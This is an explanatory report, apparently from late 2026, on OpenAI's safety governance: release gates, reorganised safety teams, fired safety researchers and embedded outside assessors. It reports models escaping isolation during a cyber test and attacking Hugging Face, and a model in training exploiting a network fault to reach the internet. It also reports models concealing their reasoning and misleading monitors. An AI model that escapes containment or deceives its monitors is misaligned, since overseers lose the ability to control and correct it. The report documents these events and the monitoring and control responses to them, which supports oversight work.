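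Mission Alignment may not have been a safety team. Platformer says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, but Ropek quotes a company description about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If its staff mostly explained the mission to colleagues and the public, disbanding it had little effect on how OpenAI handled dangerous models.

### Whether the work ended or moved

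Dissolving a safety team can improve safety if its researchers join the people training the next model, where they can change the model directly. A separate group may develop methods that those people never use. Altman and Brockman's call for "a very tight feedback loop" fits that argument. But the safety work may then have no budget of its own and no senior person whose job is to defend it. Superalignment had already lost most of that protection before OpenAI dissolved it.

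Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August. His figures are approximate and he was a critic of the company, but the loss is too large to be ordinary turnover. With 20% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose about six people in a year, and this one lost about 14 in much less time. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

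Kokotajlo also said, in the company's favor, that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so part of the research continued. But a researcher who had worked with Brundage resigned after the AGI Readiness team closed, and told colleagues she could not see a place for her to continue that kind of policy work.

OpenAI kept its economic research, but a staff member later quit, alleging that it was drifting into advocacy for AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that the team rigorously analyses how AI is shaping the economy. If the allegation is true, a research team can formally survive a reorganisation and still lose the independence that made it useful.

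The best test would be to compare the compute and staff devoted to the same research questions, and the results, before and after each change. Outsiders can count only the published papers, and a drop in that count could mean either that OpenAI was doing less research or that it was publishing less of it. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what could be published.

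Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both left for Anthropic, and some of the research moved with them. Their work could still help the field, but they no longer had any say inside OpenAI.

Goldman cites the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered the fear of AGI overblown and in 2024 thought the technology was decades away. On their view, the loss of the Superalignment team mattered little, and OpenAI was right to concentrate on the models it already had. But Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling those models came from researchers working on AGI safety.

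## Who decides on releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, takes advice from an internal committee and decides whether to release a model. The board can reverse the decision. After Leike resigned in May 2024, Altman and Brockman promised more testing of the models OpenAI was developing. The Preparedness team, which the company had created in October 2023 to find out whether its models could help cause a catastrophe, was responsible for much of that testing but could not block a launch.

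### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI set out the procedure in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The original version had four risk levels, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the four levels with two thresholds. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 rules appear to remain in force.

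Those rules cover three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

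Evaluators start with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get round the refusals. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. They then send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The SAG either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper work, such as trials by outside experts.

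If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI instructs the SAG to avoid disrupting launch schedules where it can, by making recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

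The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends every recommendation to the chief executive or his designate, who decides whether to launch and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, so members who oppose a launch can be reappointed only by the executive they opposed. Leadership picks the group's chair, pays for the safeguards and can make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI wrote that the group has no power to "filibuster".

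The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. On paper, this is the strongest power anyone in the process holds, but the directors are furthest from the work and rely largely on what management tells them. An earlier board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

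OpenAI has a release gate, but the chief executive, who controls it, also answers for the company's growth. This arrangement is reasonable in some ways, because somebody has to weigh risks against benefits, and a committee with a veto might block harmless models to protect itself from blame. But unless the board intervenes, the gate is only as strict as the chief executive wants.

The wording of the standard gives him more discretion. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. A SAG member who thought a launch was too risky would struggle to prove that it broke the rules.

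Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so staff could find out if leadership had overruled the SAG. It is less certain what they could do about it, since OpenAI has fired three safety researchers who had argued for more outside scrutiny.

Legislation has added duties to this chain without changing who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers harms on a much smaller scale, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee that risk for EU purposes. The company refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves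 a deployment.

### Early tests of the process

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness team, it ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. As OpenAI described it in 2023, the board had to approve either company's deployment of models above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first such model. In June 2024 the New York Times reported Daniel Kokotajlo's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed the story and later acknowledged the test. If Kokotajlo is right that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it found out, the board failed on the first model it was meant to cover, and Microsoft faced no visible consequences for bypassing it.

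The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 tested the new framework. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness team's tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. A member of the team told the Post that the tests had been adequate, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. Even if both were right, the order of events put the evaluators in a weak position. If they had found a serious problem, they would have had only a few days' work with which to persuade executives to cancel a launch that the company was already preparing to celebrate.

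OpenAI later deliberately sped up its testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 revision of the framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness, said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance". Automated tests let a small team check many versions of a model, which matters when releases come every few weeks, but they can miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

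The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

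The argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability from OpenAI's customers protects hardly anyone if attackers can already get it elsewhere. But staying more protective than a careless rival is a low standard. If OpenAI's protections rated eight out of ten and the rival's two, for example, OpenAI could drop to three and still meet it. The only real limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A third company with a similar clause could use OpenAI's weaker protections to justify lowering its own.

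### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity test meant to measure the danger they posed, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The attack exposed a weakness in the order of OpenAI's checks. The company required security controls for High models during development, but the SAG's main review came later, before deployment, and the framework had no step at which the group approved an individual test.

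OpenAI had already found that its pre-deployment evaluations missed some kinds of failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model built for long-running tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure. In response, OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. The pause caused fairly little disruption because only a limited group inside the company was using the model.

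The pauses that followed in August cost more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. The largest such run it had planned stayed on hold longer. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A spokesperson said customers would not directly pay for the monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

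Press accounts do not identify who ordered the pauses or report what the SAG advised. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, publicly defended them. She said researchers would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

It is hard to separate the effect of the attack from that of the safety staff. One of the two reasons for the pauses came from OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause any work on the model that did not meet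 stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI described the wider changes as a general tightening of standards and not solely a response to the breach. But the ban on running models with internet access directly followed the attack, and OpenAI's staff could have made the same case for tighter controls a month earlier.

OpenAI also changed who can stop work in progress. Automated monitors now look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in a launch review an evaluator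 with concerns usually has to make the case against launching.

The procedure is slow compared with how fast models act, and a model could keep acting for an hour if both steps took the full time allowed. In November OpenAI introduced a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of any delay would therefore come from people deciding whether to give the order.

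### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

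Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It wrote at the time that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra reached the Critical level before that update. OpenAI announced the rating and the safeguards it thought Critical abilities required in the same post, and two days later it published the system card for the model's launch.

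OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, since it stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and specified the safeguards before release. A critic could answer that the company wrote the standard when the product it would apply to was nearly finished. A standard written in 2025, before anyone knew what Astra could do or how much a delay would cost, would have been harder to tailor to the model.

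The rating changed the product. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for a public release but limited access to the model's cybersecurity abilities, and it had already delayed parts of Astra's development, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI's ordinary process of evaluation and classification affecting what customers received. The restriction may have been a stage in the rollout rather than a lasting sacrifice, since OpenAI announced a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

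OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. The institute also tested how well people could monitor the model. Under the 2025 framework, however, OpenAI decides whether a launch warrants outside testing, and neither organisation could have stopped the release.

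OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour, InfoQ reported. This weakened the case for release, because monitoring is one of OpenAI's main safeguards, but the company released the model anyway. Publishing the finding counts in its favour. Readers can see from the card that OpenAI accepted a known weakness, but not who argued for accepting it.

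### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. This time OpenAI stopped far more work than the single run that had gone wrong, but the incident showed that the August measures, though burdensome, had left a gap that a model could find within weeks.

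OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It published no figure for the loss. The pause covered training and evaluation, while products already on sale kept earning money, at a rate of about $40 billion a year by August, according to people familiar with the matter cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost little immediate revenue, but it gave up some of its lead over rivals, which may matter a great deal in a race.

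OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a week after the incident. The evidence was the model's poor results in the company's own tests, which Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, had cited publicly. OpenAI had already planned a month for the launch, so it had more to lose than when it restricted a model whose release terms were still open. No published record shows that Jain's staff prevailed over product executives who wanted to launch. Everyone may have agreed to shelve the model, especially so soon after two embarrassing escapes.

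In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it was holding the model back while it took more time to meet its safety standards. By then it had published a safety report for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and listed another, GPT-6.1 Sol, among its latest releases. Holding back one model rather than the whole generation made caution easier, and it is also how a release gate should work, stopping the model that failed and letting the others through.

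### Approval before each stage

In its November post, OpenAI described a series of approvals that starts well before launch. The company first trains and tests a model in isolation during research, then gives it to employees for practical work, and finally releases it to the public. At each stage, staff evaluate both the model and its safeguards, and the model needs a safety review to advance. An employee with access to internal systems can give a model far more reach than a customer can, so a review before internal use covers a danger that a launch review would miss.

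The advisers' place in this sequence is less clearly defined. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, every covered model must go to the SAG before deployment, and "may" could mean only that minor decisions do not need a committee. It could also let the people running a project decide when to involve one. OpenAI could clarify this in its new framework by naming who signs each approval and which decisions must go to the SAG.

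The company also wants to base approvals on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, a method taken from safety-critical industries. At present, the SAG may conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if evaluators run the agreed tests and find nothing alarming. With a safety case, the developers would have to explain why the model is safe, and missing evidence would count against them.

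OpenAI's commitment to safety cases is still cautious. In guidelines published on 29 September, it called them "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They included one rule that could work as a gate, under which developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds that block them from proceeding. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that these and its other new requirements were slowing releases.

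OpenAI both writes and judges its own safety cases, whereas in nuclear power a regulator must accept the operator's case. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed an agreed level of ability, but they left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

### Separate or integrated safety teams

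OpenAI made most of these decisions just after reorganising the staff who advise on them. In July 2026 it put the safety teams under Glaese, whose post was new. Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain became his interim replacement. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

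The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Both sides agree that senior specialists now do the work, and disagree only about whether those specialists still form a team.

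The dispute is partly about wording, but it also has a practical side. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness within Safety Systems, who would run evaluations, set thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). One person would have had an overall view of the dangers and the job of acting on it. The spokesperson's statement mentioned three subject leaders and Jain, who also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety systems. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by saying whether anyone still holds the head of preparedness job full time. The 2025 framework does not require that role or specify which team writes the reports for the SAG, so OpenAI could have dissolved the team without violating the framework.

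Some employees saw the constant reshuffling as a sign of instability as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, ETV Bharat reported. The Financial Times listed Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, among the recent departures, along with Heidecke.

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for integration. The danger arose during research, so a separate team that reviews finished models would have stepped in too late. Someone who runs both research and safety can also order researchers to stop, as Glaese's remark in August suggests, while an outside adviser has to persuade them. OpenAI's largest pauses, the restrictions on Astra, and the shelving of its successor all came after the reorganisation, which counts against the claim that it left the safety staff powerless.

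But those decisions came within about three months of a public scandal, while politicians and journalists were watching. Separation matters more in quieter times, when a test result is ambiguous and a rival is about to launch. Glaese would then have to choose between two goals she is responsible for, and research progress is much easier to measure than prevented accidents. Jain's staff would know that the person assessing their careers also wanted the model finished.

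OpenAI could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by keeping its testers among the researchers and having a small independent group check their conclusions and report directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee became better equipped to use such reports in September, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined it and the board. A day later he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, but he understands the technical evidence and has shown that he will contradict the company in public. Under the present reporting line, an evaluator's warning would normally pass through Jain,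 Glaese and the chief executive before it reached him.

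## Safety staff who object, and outside assessors

Employees who think their AI company is ignoring a danger can go over their manager's head, talk to outside experts or speak publicly. At OpenAI, people who did these things have risked losing their jobs or shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, claimed that the company fired him in 2024 for taking security concerns to the board. Tomek Korbak said in 2026 that he had lost his job over the way he talked to an outside evaluator. Until May 2024, former employees who criticised OpenAI in public could lose their shares.

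### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Within days of Jan Leike's resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to a passage by Piper that the programmer Willison reposted on his blog. Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing and said he had expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

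These terms made it hard to tell whether a former safety researcher who said nothing was satisfied with OpenAI or had signed away the right to complain. According to The Decoder, Altman later said that in May 2024 the company had removed both the equity clause and the duty to remain silent so that employees would feel comfortable raising concerns.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential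 information after every other channel had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names.

Dropping the exit clauses helped people who had left, but OpenAI could still fire those who stayed. It had accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said it also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project, and that such conversations were normal at the company. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi wrote that he had seen nobody deny this account.

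### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three researchers, later identified as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

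An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal's sources said the information had gone to an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

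A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about the technique behind Astra, which had raised fears that the model would be harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they talked to outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff continue talking openly with researchers elsewhere.

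Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

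OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. The company said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the letter described, had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, though, as Zvi pointed out, it would have endorsed them whether or not it meant to follow them.

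OpenAI has not made public what the researchers shared, which rules they broke or whether all three did the same thing. Korbak and Wang say they were given very different explanations, his about conversations with an evaluator and hers about an executive's mailbox. A fair inquiry into three close colleagues could turn up unrelated breaches, but so could a search for an excuse to remove them. It would help to know whether OpenAI had only warned other employees who did the same things. The board's Safety and Security Committee could read the file and say whether it agreed with the decision, without publishing anyone's personnel record.

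The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares might want to tell METR about a fault in a monitoring system. If she thinks there is a 0.1% chance of being fired for it, the conversation has an expected cost of $2,000. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the expected cost becomes $100,000. She doesn't know OpenAI's true motive, so it doesn't affect her calculation. A specific explanation would lower her estimate. If she knew that the offence was reading an executive's email, she could avoid doing that and still talk to METR. The letter included a similar request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

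The law gives limited protection to safety staff who object. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI covers those who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to deal with it. It does not list nonprofit evaluators among the recipients, so an employee who talks to one depends largely on the company's own rules.

Nobody has measured how many people at OpenAI now keep quiet. The claim that colleagues are afraid comes from the researchers the company fired. There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism from staff before October. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

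### Robinson's case for experience from other industries

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay explaining why he left, quoted by Zvi, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or keeping the financial system stable. He thought AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's inevitable mistake could not cause a disaster.

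Robinson was therefore criticising a system he had helped to build. He thought specific rules and new laws mattered less than the culture of the people applying them. The Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test rather than with a release, fits his diagnosis. Reactor operators expect individual barriers to fail on an ordinary working day and plan for it.

His remark about colleagues is a recollection, not a staffing count. Still, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was less persuaded by attacks on the company's practice of learning from model releases. He argued that if further scaling has become too dangerous, the industry will have learned that from releasing models. Miles Brundage answered that a company learns little by releasing a model with flaws it already knows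 about.

Experience from aviation would also not solve one problem. Robinson himself said nobody yet knows how to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when people aren't watching. He called this a question for science rather than engineering, and wanted it answered before companies built significantly more capable systems.

### Petitions and anonymous sources

Employees take less individual risk when many of them speak together. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asked the US government to pace the development of AI. She guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 wanted their own company to drop a contract. The petition's signatories appealed instead to the government, which could slow every company at once, so they weren't asking any employer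 to fall behind its rivals alone.

A petition can show how many people are worried, but it rarely contains evidence about particular models, since the signatories owe their employers confidentiality. Anonymous sources can be more specific. Business Standard, summarising an Axios report of 24 November 2026, describes employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who feared that their companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some of these models were reportedly far ahead of anything on sale. The sources said that some had shown signs of concealing their reasoning, or had produced misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. Some employees favoured restricting access, while others questioned whether their companies should train stronger models before developing better safety methods.

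Readers cannot tell how many employees share these doubts or how strong the signs of concealment were. OpenAI had admitted in Astra's system card that the model's written reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour, which makes the sources' claim more plausible but does not confirm it for newer models. Someone who has access to the models but does not work for OpenAI would have to check.

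### The promise of employee-like access

Embedded assessors are meant to be those people. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had already tried smaller versions. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and met some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The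 company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts.

For the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, found the agents' output often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Greenblatt made this criticism of the agents publicly himself.

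*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), proposes a fuller arrangement. It recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate disputes. Under the proposal, they would at a minimum examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Charnock and colleagues define sufficient access as the access an employee doing a similar risk assessment would have. This standard is fairly easy to check and doesn't require the company to open every document.

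OpenAI published its own principles for assessors a day later. They included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because publishing that finding doesn't add to the danger.

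### What the November agreements allow

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The four organisations' tasks differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
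|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may freely interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
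| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The two sides have also tentatively agreed on a broader test of monitoring but haven't settled its scope. Goodfire's role is more like a contractor's than an auditor's. Zvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

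Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

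Transluce also says that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Because Transluce wants the project to succeed, its statement is stronger evidence that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised than any critic's complaint.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She said interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Balesni said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating about something Altman had already promised.

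OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). It said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers used.

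OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of these limits. An assessor who leaves for a rival could take secrets with them, and the company's Slack presumably contains personal and commercial matters that no safety evaluator needs. But OpenAI could exclude those channels and still open the ones where researchers discuss a training run. METR had proposed in October that outside investigators should ideally get the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR's proposal.

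Zvi says none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 could come closer, since OpenAI says it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Anthropic's pledge should be judged the same way, by whether outsiders can compare the company's decisions with its rules and publish what they find.

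### Confirming what employees cannot say

In principle, an assessor can find evidence to confirm a rumour. Apollo will examine claims that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Employees expressed doubts to Axios about very similar claims. An employee who cannot publish a transcript could tell Apollo which training run to look at, and Apollo could then find the transcript in OpenAI's records and report it as its own finding.

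Apollo's terms make that harder. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The employee therefore cannot give a confidential tip, and after the October dismissals few people would want OpenAI to learn that they had tried.

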